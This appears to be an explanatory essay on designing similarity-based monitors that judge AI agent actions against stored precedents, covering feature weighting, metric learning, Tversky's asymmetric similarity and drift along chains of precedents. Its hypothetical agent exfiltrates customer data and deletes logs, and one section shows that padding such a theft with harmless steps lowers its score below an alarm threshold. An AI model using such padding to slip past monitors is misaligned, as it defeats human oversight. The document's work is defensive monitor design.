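$$\text{overlap}(N,P)=\frac{2+w}{5+w}\qquad\text{overlap}(N,Q)=\frac{4}{5+w}$$

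| Weight of the unissued credential | N with P | N with Q | Risk score from a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 0.67 |

The last column repeats the earlier vote between P and Q, in which each counts for 1 divided by its distance from N. P and Q are equally far from N at a weight of 2. At any higher weight, P is nearer and the verdict on N changes from harmless to harmful. N sets off an alarm with a threshold of 0.6 only when the weight is above 2.5. Between 2 and 2.5, a monitor that copies the nearest precedent's verdict therefore stops N, but one that uses this threshold lets it through.

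A weight of 3 assumes that having an unissued credential in common makes two actions as similar as having the copying, the sending and an intact log all in common. A company could defend this by pointing to past incidents in which unissued credentials accompanied real harm, or to a policy that treats access rules as more important than good intentions. The weight would be harder to defend if the builder had tried several and stopped when N came out as expected.

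The credential's weight makes all cases that share the credential more alike, whatever their verdicts, so it does not mark the credential as dangerous. Suppose the library gained a harmless precedent in which an agent copied customer data for its task during an outage, with a colleague's credential and a manager's approval, and left its log intact. That case would match N on every current feature and score 1, whatever the credential's weight. To distinguish the two cases, the builder would have to add a feature for the manager's approval.

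The effect of a weight also depends on how the list is written. "Uses an issued credential" is a separate entry, although it records the other side of the same fact. If the builder gives both entries a weight of 3, N's score with P stays at 0.625, but its score with Q falls to 4/10 = 0.40. P becomes the nearer precedent once the weight on both entries passes about 1.65, compared with 2 if the builder raises only one.

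### Weights set by trial

*AgentAuditor*, the system by Luo and colleagues for judging logs of agent behaviour, gives weights to whole descriptions. The weights come in after the system has picked out the eight stored cases whose logs are closest to the new one. It ranks those eight by the tags that a language model wrote for the setting, the type of risk and the agent's behaviour, each with its own embedding of 512 numbers. For a new log i and a stored case j, the total that decides the ranking is

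$$\text{score}(i,j)=w_s\cos(s_i,s_j)+w_r\cos(r_i,r_j)+w_b\cos(b_i,b_j)$$

where s, r and b are the embeddings of the setting, the risk and the behaviour. The language model that judges the new log then reads the three cases with the highest totals.

The weights determine how much similarity on one feature can make up for a difference on another. Suppose stored case A has similarities of 0.9 for setting, 0.4 for risk and 0.6 for behaviour, and case B has 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6. With equal weights, B scores higher, by 2.0 to 1.9. If setting counts double, A scores higher, by 2.8 to 2.5. A ranks above B whenever the weight on setting is more than 1.25 times the weight on risk. For a log about a sales department, the weights could determine whether the judge reads another sales case with a different danger or a hospital case with the same danger.

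The whole log has no weight in this total, but it determines which cases make the first eight, and any other case is excluded however well its tags match. This step could exclude a case that involves the same danger but is worded very differently.

Equal weights would not give the three tags equal influence either, because a tag whose similarities vary more has more effect on the rankings. If the similarities for setting ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across the library, while those for behaviour all fell between 0.75 and 0.80, setting would decide most of the rankings. To see how much each tag counts, a builder should check the spread of its similarities as well as its weight.

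Choosing tags also involves partly judging the action. Luo and colleagues give "tool misuse" as an example of a behaviour tag. A model that applies this tag to N has already partly judged N to be harmful, and the system will then look for other cases of tool misuse. If the model had written "completed the assigned export" instead, the system would have found different precedents. A tagging error can therefore bring in precedents that seem to confirm it.

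Luo and colleagues chose the weights by experiment, and they say it remains to be seen how widely such settings apply and how to interpret them. In their tests, removing the tags lowered accuracy on the R-Judge test set from 96.1% to 94.1%, a difference of about 11 logs out of 540. Accuracy was 91.3% when they used the fourth, fifth and sixth best cases instead of the top three, and 83.3% when they left out the written reasoning. The tag test removed the tags altogether, so we can't tell from it whether other weights would have done better. The results suggest that with this judge the exact weights matter less than giving it similar cases and good reasoning to read.

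The choice of embedding made a larger difference than the tags. A small embedding model called MiniLM gave 88.1%. Luo and colleagues chose Nomic, which gave 96.1% with 512 numbers for each text but 93.6% with 768. The length of the embedding, which few people would think of as a judgement about likeness, therefore mattered about as much as the tags. They compared these settings on R-Judge, so the 96.1% may be somewhat too high. But the same settings also brought large gains on their other test sets, including two that label borderline cases by a strict and a lenient standard.

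### Weights from the features people mention

The alternative to trial and error is to get the weights from people. In a study of 12 vehicles, including buses, aeroplanes, rafts and sleds, Tversky asked 48 people to rate the similarity of each of the 66 possible pairs from 1 to 20. Another 40 people had 70 seconds per vehicle to list its characteristic features. They produced 324 features, 100 of which belonged to two or more vehicles.

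Tversky then tried to predict the first group's ratings from the second group's lists. The simplest way was to count the features that two vehicles shared and the features that only one of them had. Together, the two counts had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. This method treats every feature as equally important, even if only one person listed it.

The second way took account of how often people mentioned each feature. For a feature that two vehicles share, the weight was

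$$\frac{X_a X_b}{N_X}$$

Here X_a and X_b are the shares of people who listed the feature for each vehicle, and N_X is the number of vehicles that have it. Suppose 60% of people listed "has wheels" for a car and 50% for a bus, and eight vehicles had the feature. Its weight for that pair would be 0.6 × 0.5 / 8 = 0.04. If 40% listed "has an engine" for both, and four vehicles had it, its weight would be the same, 0.4 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.04. Fewer people listed the engine, but it is better evidence of which vehicles belong together. If only one of the two vehicles had a feature, its weight was the share of people who listed it. With these weights the correlation rose to 0.87.

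A safety team could do the same with its own reviewers, asking one group to list what stands out about each past incident and another to rate how alike the incidents are. The method is cheap, and the team can read every feature it produces. A low correlation between the lists and the ratings suggests that the lists are incomplete.

Tversky saw a weakness in weights of this kind. People may mention a feature often because it is easy to name or remember, even if it hardly affects how similar they find two things. In a list of incidents, "deleted the log" is vivid and would probably come up often. "Sent the file to an account in another company's part of the same cloud" might not come up at all, and would then have no weight.

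When Tversky instead derived the weights from the similarity ratings, the correlation reached 0.94. Some of that gain was inevitable, because he fitted the weights to the same ratings he then tested them against. A team that derives weights from ratings should test them on pairs of incidents it did not use for fitting.

### Weights from comparisons

Ratings from 1 to 20 are hard to give consistently. One reviewer's 12 may be another's 15, and the same reviewer's ratings may drift over an afternoon. *Active Metric Learning from Relative Comparisons* (2014) cites psychology research that found people are often inaccurate when making absolute judgements and much more reliable when making comparisons. A safety team can therefore ask reviewers "Is N more like P or more like Q?" and work out the weights from their answers.

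The technique for doing so is metric learning, in which a program adjusts a measure of distance until it agrees with examples. For a list of features, the simplest distance is

$$d^2(a,b)=\sum_f w_f\,(a_f-b_f)^2$$

where a_f is 1 if case a has feature f and 0 if it does not. The squared distance is then just the total weight of the features on which two cases differ. Unlike overlap, it gives no credit for features that they share. With every weight at 1, N is at a squared distance of 3 from P, since they differ on the assignment, the intact log and the deleted log. N is at 2 from Q, since they differ on the two entries about credentials.

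Suppose a reviewer says that N is more like P. *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data* (2013) calls such an answer a relative constraint, or training triplet, and describes metric learning as a search for the distance that best agrees with a set of constraints. The program needs a loss function, a number that measures how badly the current weights fit the answers. A common one is

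$$\text{loss}=\sum_{(i,j,k)}\max\bigl(0,\;1+d^2(x_i,x_j)-d^2(x_i,x_k)\bigr)$$

In each triplet, i is the new case, j is the precedent the reviewer chose and k is the other precedent. The loss is 0 if j is nearer to i than k is by at least 1, and it grows as the measure departs from the reviewer's answer. Most methods also add a penalty for extreme weights, so that a few odd answers don't distort the measure.

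For the one answer about N, the loss is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2. The program reduces it by lowering the weights of features that separate N from P and raising the weights of those that separate N from Q. If it changes each weight by 0.3, the weights of the assignment and the two log features fall to 0.7, and those of the two credential features rise to 1.3. The squared distances become 2.1 and 2.6, so P is now nearer, but the loss is still 0.5 because the gap between them is smaller than 1. After a second change of the same size, the squared distances are 1.2 and 3.2, and the loss is 0.

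The weights on copying and sending did not change because all three cases have those features, so the answer gave no information about them. The five weights that changed all changed by the same amount. One answer is not enough to determine whether the reviewer cares a lot about credentials or very little about logs. Another question could help distinguish these possibilities, for instance by comparing N with one case that differs only in the credential and another that differs only in the log.

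The choice of questions matters because there are so many. With 100 cases, each could be the new case in a question about any two of the other 99, which makes 485,100 questions. *Active Metric Learning from Relative Comparisons* proposes letting the program select the questions whose answers should improve the measure most.

The wording of the question matters too. *metric-learn* (2019), which describes a Python library of such methods, points out that triplets can train a measure on one attribute, such as hair colour in photographs of faces. A reviewer asked "Which of these is N more like?" may answer based on the tool or the department. The monitor needs reviewers to compare possible harm, so a better question is "Which of these is closer to N in the harm it could do?" The team would also have to decide what to do when reviewers disagree, since the program will otherwise choose weights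 somewhere in between.

One weight per feature cannot express combinations. A reviewer might see little harm in an unissued credential within the company and little in an authorised export, but great harm in the two together. The more general form is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{(a-b)^{\top}M(a-b)}$$

M is a square table of numbers. Its diagonal holds the ordinary weights, and the other entries make differences on two features count for more or less when they occur together than they would separately. As *metric-learn* explains, M can be written as LᵀL, so the program in effect learns a new space, where each coordinate is a weighted mixture of the old features, and measures ordinary distance there.

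Learning M takes more answers than learning one weight per feature. For the seven features in the example, M has 28 separate numbers instead of 7, and for an embedding of 384 numbers, like the one in kNNGuard, it has 73,920. *Metric Learning in an RKHS* (2025) goes further and allows curved relationships between features, arguing that human judgements involve interactions among several features. It proves the first general limits on how many comparisons such methods need and how large their errors on new comparisons can be. A safety team with a few hundred answers would probably do better with one weight per feature, which its reviewers can also read and dispute.

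### Whether embeddings already agree with people

Collecting answers would be unnecessary if embeddings already ranked cases as people do. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, tested this with a website where 115 participants each made 25 choices between two pairs of items, picking the pair whose items were more alike. The items were single words or pictures of what the words stand for. Li and colleagues checked how often 12 widely used embedding models gave the higher cosine similarity to the pair the participant had chosen.

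The models agreed with people only some of the time. Text-only models agreed more often overall than models that also handle pictures, which did worst when both pairs consisted of words. But the website formed its word pairs at random, so many choices must have been between two pairs of barely related words. People disagree with each other on such questions, so no model can match them all.

*Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) found a closer relationship. The study tested how well several embeddings predicted people's judgements of the similarity of written descriptions. The best text embedding, Ada, had a strong and reliable effect. People tended to find two descriptions more similar when Ada put them closer together. This effect is not a rate of agreement, so it can't be compared directly with what Li and colleagues measured.

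The two studies' results may differ because of the material they used. Descriptions written for one task have a lot in common, and people are likely to notice the remaining differences, whereas two random pairs of words offer no obvious basis for comparison. Neither study used agent actions, so a safety team would have to test an embedding on its own cases.

The team can reuse its triplets to test the embedding, by counting how often it places the new case nearer to the precedent that the reviewers chose. The test should include plenty of surface twins, cases that look alike but differ in danger, because they are rare among randomly chosen cases and a good average could hide repeated failures on them. For example, the new case might be an agent that posts passwords to an attacker's server. One precedent could be an agent that uses the same tool to post usage statistics to its own team's server,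 and the other an agent that emails passwords to an outsider. If the reviewers choose the email case but the embedding places the new case nearer to the statistics case, the embedding is giving more weight to the tool than to the danger.

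## Choosing the direction of the comparison

Weighted overlap, cosine similarity and squared distance all give the same score whether a monitor compares N with P or P with N. When people judge similarity, the order sometimes matters, and it can matter for a monitor too. Its builder can lower the score for features that only the new action has, features that only the precedent has, or both, and this choice affects which dangerous actions the monitor lets through.

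### The three axioms of distance

In mathematics, a distance has to obey three axioms. If δ(a,b) is the distance between a and b, they are:

- minimality: δ(a,b) ≥ δ(a,a) = 0, so everything is at distance zero from itself and nothing is closer than that
- symmetry: δ(a,b) = δ(b,a)
- the triangle inequality: δ(a,b) + δ(b,c) ≥ δ(a,c), so a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

Most psychologists before 1977 treated similarity as closeness in a space, which assumes minimality, symmetry and the triangle inequality. Tversky doubted that any of these describes how people judge similarity. Against minimality, he pointed out that people recognise some pairs of identical things as identical more reliably than others, and that in some recognition experiments they identify an object as a different one more often than as itself. Against symmetry, he noted that we say an ellipse is like a circle,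 or that a portrait resembles the person, and seldom the reverse.

His example against the triangle inequality came from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because the two are near each other, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. The example suggests that the inequality fails but doesn't refute it, because similarity ratings have no natural zero. Corter (1987) explains in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis* that adding a large enough constant to every distance always makes the inequality hold. For example, distances of 2, 2 and 9 violate it, but adding 5 to each gives 7, 7 and 14, which satisfy it.

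### A separate weight for each side

Tversky replaced distance with a comparison of features. Let A and B be the sets of features that a and b have. A ∩ B is then what they share, A − B is what only a has, and B − A is what only b has. The function f gives the total weight of a set of features. In his contrast model, the similarity of a to b is

$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

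where θ, α and β are numbers of zero or more. Here a is always the new case and b the precedent, unless the text says that they swap places. So θ weights what the two share, α weights what only the new case has, and β weights what only the precedent has.

N and P share three features. N has two that P lacks, the assignment and the intact log, and P has one that N lacks, the deleted log. With equal feature weights, θ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0, the similarity of N to P is 3 − 2 = 1. If they swap places, the similarity of P to N is 3 − 1 = 2. Subtracting one formula from the other shows when the order matters:

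$$S(a,b)-S(b,a)=(\alpha-\beta)\,[f(B-A)-f(A-B)]$$

The two directions give the same score only if α equals β, or if the features that only a has weigh as much as those that only b has. Tversky expected α to be larger than β in human judgements, because someone asked how similar a is to b concentrates on a. When α is larger, a seems more similar to b than b does to a if the features that only a has weigh less than those that only b has. Tversky and Gati, in *Studies of Similarity*, give the example of a toy train, which is quite similar to a real train because the real train has most of its features. A real train is less similar to a toy train, because it has many features that the toy lacks.

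The ratio model uses the same parts but keeps the score between 0 and 1:

$$S(a,b)=\frac{f(A\cap B)}{f(A\cap B)+\alpha f(A-B)+\beta f(B-A)}$$

The ratio model is the same as weighted overlap when α = β = 1. If the two cases share any features, the ratio model is asymmetric under the same conditions as the contrast model.

### Countries, letters and Morse code

Tversky and Gati tested the prediction on 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse, and for every other pair, a majority also preferred to put the prominent country second. Two groups of 77 then rated how similar the countries were on a 20-point scale, with each group seeing the pairs in the opposite order. Ratings were higher when the prominent country came second, but only by 0.42 points on average. North Korea's similarity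 to China averaged about 14.2, and China's to North Korea about 13.1. For some pairs, such as Japan and the Philippines, ratings were higher when the prominent country came first.

An experiment by Tversky and Yoav Cohen measured mistakes instead of opinions, which is closer to what matters in a monitor. Two block letters flashed on a screen for about a thousandth of a second each, and 32 people said whether the letters were the same. They knew one letter, the standard, in advance. They wrongly said "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard included the other letter, as E includes F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter included the standard.

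Morse code data that Ernst Rothkopf had collected from 598 people showed a similar result. Of the 555 comparisons between signals of different lengths, people said "same" more often when the shorter signal came first in 336, and more often when the longer one came first in 181. This is weaker support because nobody told these people which signal was the standard. Tversky assumed that α is larger than β and that longer signals are more prominent, then inferred from the result itself that people had compared the first signal with the second.

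### Doubts about the asymmetry

Other psychologists accepted asymmetries like these but explained them differently. Carol Krumhansl proposed in 1978 that similarity is still a distance, but that things seem less alike when many similar things surround them. If people pay more attention to the surroundings of one item than of the other, the comparison becomes asymmetric. Corter tested the idea in six experiments. In one, 51 students rated the similarity of ellipses, and adding three near-copies of one ellipse did not make it seem less like the others, contrary to Krumhansl's prediction. Crowding an item with similar ones also had no effect in two more rating experiments or in two where people judged whether items were the same. It did affect people's answers when they had to identify a single item, so Corter concluded that crowding influences the choice of a response and has little to do with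 similarity.

Robert Nosofsky argued in 1991 that asymmetries often come from properties of single items. According to Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, Nosofsky worked with a model that adds a bias for each item to a similarity that is the same in both directions. The contrast model can take this form as well. If feature weights simply add up, then f(A − B) = f(A) − f(A ∩ B), and the formula becomes

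$$S(a,b)=(\theta+\alpha+\beta)f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A)-\beta f(B)$$

The shared features now count equally in both directions, and any asymmetry comes from terms that depend only on a or only on b. A builder can therefore keep a symmetric measure and store one extra number for each case. Johannesson multiplies the symmetric similarity by the precedent's prominence and divides it by the new case's prominence. If P had a prominence of 1 and N of 0.8, their overlap of 0.50 would become 0.63 when N is compared with P and 0.40 when P is compared with N.

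The more serious doubt is whether people's ratings are reliably asymmetric. In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) tried to extend the country study but could not reproduce its result. Their 84 students rated the similarity of animal pairs at an average of 4.88 out of 9 in either order, and their ratings of country pairs did not differ reliably by order. A second experiment, with 30 varied pairs such as brain and computer, also found no reliable difference. Ratings differed only when the same people rated each pair in both orders, one straight after the other, and the difference was small (4.22 against 3.97). That format may have suggested that the order should matter.

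Aguilar and Medin found that people listed more distinctive features for the thing they were comparing than for the thing they compared it with. People seem to pay more attention to the first, as Tversky supposed, even though the order hardly changes their ratings. A safety team that collects ratings from reviewers should therefore expect the order of the cases to have a small effect at most. It can reduce the effect further by asking how similar two cases are to each other instead of how similar one is to the other.

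Language models that judge cases might have the same asymmetry. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the 21 country pairs to eight models, with three wordings and four settings for how random the answers were. In at most nine of the 96 combinations, a model rated the pairs significantly higher with the prominent country second and also treated the two orders alike when it saw both in one prompt. Chance alone would produce about five significant gaps in 96 tests. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current judges. A builder can easily test a current judge by swapping the new action and the precedent in the prompt and counting how often the verdict changes.

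### Two directions for a monitor

The builder has to choose a direction by looking at what each one measures and which mistakes it causes. Even a large and reliable asymmetry in people's similarity judgments would not settle the choice. Tversky called the axioms of his theory "descriptive rather than prescriptive", meaning that they describe how people judge, not how anyone should.

With α = 1 and β = 0, the ratio model gives the share of the new action's features that the precedent also has. With α = 0 and β = 1, it gives the share of the precedent's features that the new action also has. Suppose N's agent also reads a calendar, formats a report, checks the disk space and renames a folder, and the monitor records each of these harmless steps as a feature.

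| Measure | N with P | N with four harmless steps, with P |
|---|---|---|
| share of the new action (α = 1, β = 0) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| share of the precedent (α = 0, β = 1) | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| weighted overlap (α = β = 1) | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| cosine similarity | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Only the share of the precedent stays the same when ordinary steps are added. Under the other measures, an agent can make a theft look less like past thefts by surrounding it with ordinary work. This can happen unintentionally, since any long run contains plenty of it. With cosine similarity and an alarm threshold of 0.6, N triggers the alarm on its own but not with the four extra steps.

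Scoring by the share of the new action's features that also appear in the past case causes false alarms too when the new action has very few features. An agent that copies customer data into a backup folder and does nothing else may have just one recorded feature. P has that feature too, so the score is 1, although no data has left the company.

Scoring an action by the share of the precedent's features it has causes false alarms when the precedent's record is too short. If the library described P only as copying customer data and sending it outside, the authorised export Q would score 1 against P. This measure can also miss a theft that lacks some of the precedent's features. A theft that uses an issued credential and leaves the log alone has only two of P's four features, so it scores 0.50.

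α and β can also take values in between. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, N's similarity to P is 0.71 and drops to 0.60 when the four harmless steps are added, so padding still helps a thief, but much less.

### Inferring harm from a known case

There is a principled argument for using the share of the precedent when the precedent is harmful. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, extend Shepard's reasoning about the harmful berry from regions of a space to sets of any kind. Someone knows that x has a certain consequence and wants to know how likely y is to have it too. Every set of things that might have the consequence is a hypothesis, and each hypothesis has a weight. Only hypotheses that include x are still possible, so the probability for y is

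$$\frac{\text{weight of hypotheses that include both } x \text{ and } y}{\text{weight of hypotheses that include } x}$$

If each feature picks out one such set, this is the ratio model with α = 0 and β = 1. Suppose one of P's four features made it harmful, and each is equally likely to have done so. N has three of the four, so the probability that N is harmful for the same reason is 3/4. N's assignment and intact log don't change this probability, because P had neither and they can't be what made P harmful.

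That last step needs care, since P may have been harmful precisely because its task did not call for the copy. The builder can record the missing permission as a fifth feature of P. N still has only three of P's features, so the score falls to 0.60. A monitor that compares in this direction therefore needs a library that records what was absent from each incident as well as what happened. Otherwise, evidence in an agent's favour will have no effect.

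Gentner (2002) objects in *Exhuming similarity* that these weights reverse Tversky's, in which α is larger. The reversed weights imply that China is more like Nepal than Nepal is like China, whereas people usually say the opposite. This seems right as a criticism of a theory of human similarity, although Aguilar and Medin's weak results make ratings an unreliable test. Tenenbaum and Griffiths allow that similarity may depend on generalising in either direction, or in both. Poth (2022) argues in *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation* that their account should complement explanations based on similarity instead of replacing them.

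The objection matters less for a monitor, which has to predict harm rather than reproduce ratings. It infers the verdict on the new action from the known verdict on the precedent, so the inference runs from P to N.

For harmless precedents, the comparison should run in the opposite direction. Before clearing an action, the monitor should check that a harmless precedent covers everything the agent did. Suppose an agent does everything that Q's agent did and then deletes the company's backups. The new action has all five of Q's features, so the share of Q's features that it matches is 1, and a monitor that copied the nearest precedent's verdict would allow it. The share of the new action's features that Q matches is 5/6 = 0.83, or 5/10 = 0.50 if deleting backups has a weight of 5 and the other features each have a weight of 1.

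A builder could use both directions, scoring harmful precedents by the share of the precedent and harmless ones by the share of the new action. N would then score 0.75 with P and 0.80 with Q, so Q would still be nearer. But one extra harmless step, such as reading a calendar, would lower the score with Q to 4/6 = 0.67, making P nearer and causing the monitor to stop N. This design errs towards stopping unfamiliar work, which may be acceptable if a person reviews the stopped cases but would be a nuisance if the monitor blocked them outright. The two scores also measure different things, so it would be safer to give each its own threshold than to compare them directly.

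Using one direction for both precedents doesn't settle N's case either. N scores 0.80 with Q in both directions, higher than either of its scores with P. P becomes the nearer precedent only when the unissued credential is weighted above 2, the same threshold as with weighted overlap.

### Famous incidents as the standard

According to Tversky, things are more prominent when they are intense, frequent, familiar or rich in information. A well-known data breach can be all of these. He also noted that people asked for a word they associate with "leopard" are more likely to say "tiger" than people given "tiger" are to say "leopard". Likewise, a reviewer asked what a new incident resembles may name the well-known breach, even if an obscure precedent fits better. Reviewers then tend to judge lesser incidents by their resemblance to the well-known one, and seldom by their resemblance to each other.

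The direction of the comparison can strengthen this tendency or reverse it, because famous incidents usually have longer records. Suppose an investigation adds 12 details to P's record, none of which N shares. The share of the new action stays at 0.60, because details that only P has don't lower it. Each added detail could also match some future action, so by this measure P will become the nearest precedent for more and more actions. The share of the precedent falls from 0.75 to 3/16 = 0.19, so by that measure the best-documented theft in the library would hardly ever raise an alarm.

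The simplest remedy is to describe every precedent at the same level of detail and leave out details irrelevant to the harm. The builder can also count how often each precedent is the nearest one. If one precedent is nearest to a large share of unrelated actions, it probably has a bias of the kind Nosofsky described, and the builder can subtract that bias.

### Drift along a chain of precedents

Jamaica resembles Cuba and Cuba resembles Russia, but Jamaica doesn't much resemble Russia. A monitor that adds cases to its own library can still copy a verdict from each case to the next along such a chain. Suppose the monitor labels an action harmful and stores it whenever its overlap with any harmful precedent is at least 0.60. All features have equal weights, and P is the only precedent that a person has reviewed.

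| Case | Features | Overlap with the case above | Overlap with P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | copies customer data, sends data outside, uses an unissued credential, deletes the log | | 1 |
| R1 | sends data outside, uses an unissued credential, deletes the log, runs at night | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| R2 | uses an unissued credential, deletes the log, runs at night, fills the disk | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| R3 | deletes the log, runs at night, fills the disk, restarts a server | 0.60 | 0.14 |
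| R4 | runs at night, fills the disk, restarts a server, installs an update | 0.60 | 0 |

R4 is routine maintenance and shares nothing with the theft that started the chain, but it is now a precedent labelled harmful. Every step met the same standard, so checking each addition against its nearest neighbour would not reveal the problem. Harmless labels can drift in the same way, which is more dangerous because the library may eventually clear actions that no reviewer would have approved.

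Changing the direction doesn't prevent this. All the cases have four features and each shares three with the one above, so both directional scores are 0.75 at every step. Cases can drift even faster under cosine similarity. If one case is 45 degrees from P and a second is another 45 degrees away in the same direction, each step scores 0.71, but the second case is at right angles to P and scores 0 with it.

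The builder can prevent this kind of drift by comparing each candidate only with precedents that people have reviewed. In the example, this rule would have admitted R1 and rejected R2. The builder should also record which precedent led to each stored case's label, so that if a reviewer overturns one verdict, the team can find every later verdict that depended on it.

### Direction in embeddings

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, but features that only one side has still lower it. For lists of ones and zeros, it is the square root of the product of the two directional shares. For N and P that is √(0.60 × 0.75) = 0.67, which is between the two shares. A text embedding has no such list of features, so nobody can read off the two shares or choose between them.

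Some search systems make the comparison directional by using two encoders, which are models that turn text into embeddings, one for the query and one for the stored documents. Suppose both encoders turn N into (1, 0), while P becomes (0.8, 0.6) as a document and (0.6, 0.8) as a query. Searching for N then gives P a score of 0.8, but searching for P gives N a score of 0.6. The cosine is still symmetric, so the difference comes from the encoders.

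This difference may not be the one a monitor needs. If the encoders were trained on questions paired with passages that answer them, they learned how questions relate to answers, which has little to do with whether an action contains the harmful part of an earlier incident. To test them, the builder can add harmless steps to the log of a known theft, encode the padded log as a query and check how much the padding lowers its score with the original incident.

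Another option is to build the contrast model into the network. *Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) introduces a layer in which each case and each feature is a list of numbers. A case has a feature if multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a positive number. Training sets α, β and θ along with the features.

When a layer based on the contrast model replaced the ordinary final layer of an image-recognition network, accuracy at identifying bird species rose from 36.0% to 44.9% with the rest of the network held fixed. When the whole pretrained network could adapt, accuracy was 83.7% with the new layer and 83.6% with the ordinary one. The results show that a network can learn with the contrast model, but the gain may not come from asymmetry, because the new layer also differs from the ordinary one in other ways.

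*Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) makes the comparison directional without setting α and β. It takes three documents, uses one as a condition, and applies a symmetric measure to what remains of the comparison. Swapping the documents' roles changes what remains, and therefore the score. A monitor might use the agent's instructions as the condition, so that the comparison focuses on what the agent did beyond its task. For N, that would leave the unissued credential.

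## Choosing the cases to compare with

How similar two things seem can depend on what else is being considered. For a monitor, that context is the case library, which determines which precedent is nearest to a new action and, in some designs, how much each feature counts.

### Sweden, Hungary and Austria

Tversky asked two groups of 35 people which of three countries was most like Austria. Both groups could choose Sweden or Hungary, and only the third option differed.

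| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky's explanation, which he called the diagnosticity principle, was that people sort the things in front of them into groups, then give more weight to the features that define the groups. In the first set, Poland goes naturally with Hungary, which leaves Austria with Sweden. In the second, Norway goes with Sweden, which leaves Austria with Hungary. When Tversky asked other people to divide each set into pairs, 60% put Austria with Sweden in the first set and 96% put it with Hungary in the second. Similarly, the feature "real" doesn't help to sort actual animals, because they all share it, but it becomes useful once a mermaid and a centaur are added.

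The Austria question gave an unusually large effect. The average shift across 20 such pairs of sets was 9 percentage points. A simpler explanation, called substitution, is also possible. People who think Austria is most like a Nordic country have one such option in the first set and two in the second, so their answers are divided between Sweden and Norway. Together, those two got 40% in the second set, only 9 points less than Sweden got alone in the first.

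Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the country experiment and a similar one with cartoon faces, using larger groups. Choices shifted in the direction Tversky had found, but by less than 5 points on average. They then asked people to rank all the options, which shows whether Sweden ranks above Hungary regardless of Norway's position. Across four studies, the rankings showed no reliable effect, although one of the face studies still showed a shift of 17.5 points.

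An opposite effect may be part of the reason. In *Context effects in similarity judgments*, Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues asked 210 people which of three spirals was most like a target spiral. An extra spiral that matched the target about as well as its neighbour made people choose the neighbour less often, but one that was clearly a worse match made them choose the neighbour more often. An experiment that mixes the two situations could easily find no effect.

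Tversky found a second kind of context dependence, the extension effect, by asking people for ratings instead of choices. They rated the similarity of neighbouring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland or Brazil and Uruguay. Some saw only European pairs, some only American pairs, and others a mixture. Average ratings were higher in the mixed lists. Tversky's explanation was that people counted "European" as something two countries had in common only when some of the countries on the list were not European.

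### Against fixed lists of features

Most similarity measures assume that each thing has a fixed list of features and that each pair has a fixed similarity. If so, someone who finds A more like a target than B, and B more like the target than C, should also find A more like the target than C. In *Similarity in context*, Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997) tested this with 58 students and wedge shapes that differed in angle, size and colour. Of these students, 33 made circular choices (A over B, B over C, but C over A), about twice as many as chance would produce. Most of the 33 seemed to rely on whichever property best separated the two options, and that property changed from pair to pair. However, the researchers had adjusted the shapes for each student until the three properties mattered about equally, and they found no circular choices in pilot tests without the adjustment.

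Another of their experiments used details that people tend to overlook, such as the thickness of a line. The lines in one pair of shapes were equally thick, and those in another pair differed slightly. Students who saw the pairs separately rated them about equally similar, at 265 and 259 on a scale that ran to 550. Students who saw both pairs together gave 274 to the matching pair and 224 to the other. They apparently gave credit for equal thickness only when they could see from a third shape that thickness could vary. A person or language model that reads precedents may overlook a shared feature in the same way, so it helps to include at least one precedent that lacks the feature.

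Goldstone and colleagues also ran a version of Tversky's test with drawings. The effects were only 1 or 2 percentage points and did not fit Tversky's idea about groups. They fitted better with a rule that gives more weight to features that are rare among the things in view, or with one that gives more weight to properties that vary more. A builder can put the rarity rule directly into a monitor.

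### Weights set by rarity

With fixed weights, N's overlap with P is the same whatever else is in the library. That changes if the builder calculates each feature's weight from its rarity:

$$\text{weight}=\log_2\left(\frac{\text{cases in the library}}{\text{cases with the feature}}\right)$$

A feature that every case has, such as "real" among actual animals, gets a weight of 0. A feature that half the cases have gets 1, and each further halving of that share adds 1. Rarer features get more weight because they carry more information. In an example from Goldstone and colleagues, stripes make a zebra and a tiger seem much more alike because few animals have them.

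Suppose the library holds eight cases, including P and Q, and the other six are all less similar to N than these two. Only P has an unissued credential, and each of the other features appears in four cases. The credential has a weight of log₂(8/1) = 3, and every other feature has a weight of 1. N is nearer to P, with a similarity of 0.625 to P and 0.50 to Q, as in the earlier table of credential weights. If four of the eight cases had an unissued credential, its weight would be log₂(8/4) = 1, and N would be nearer to Q, with a similarity of 0.67 to Q and 0.50 to P.

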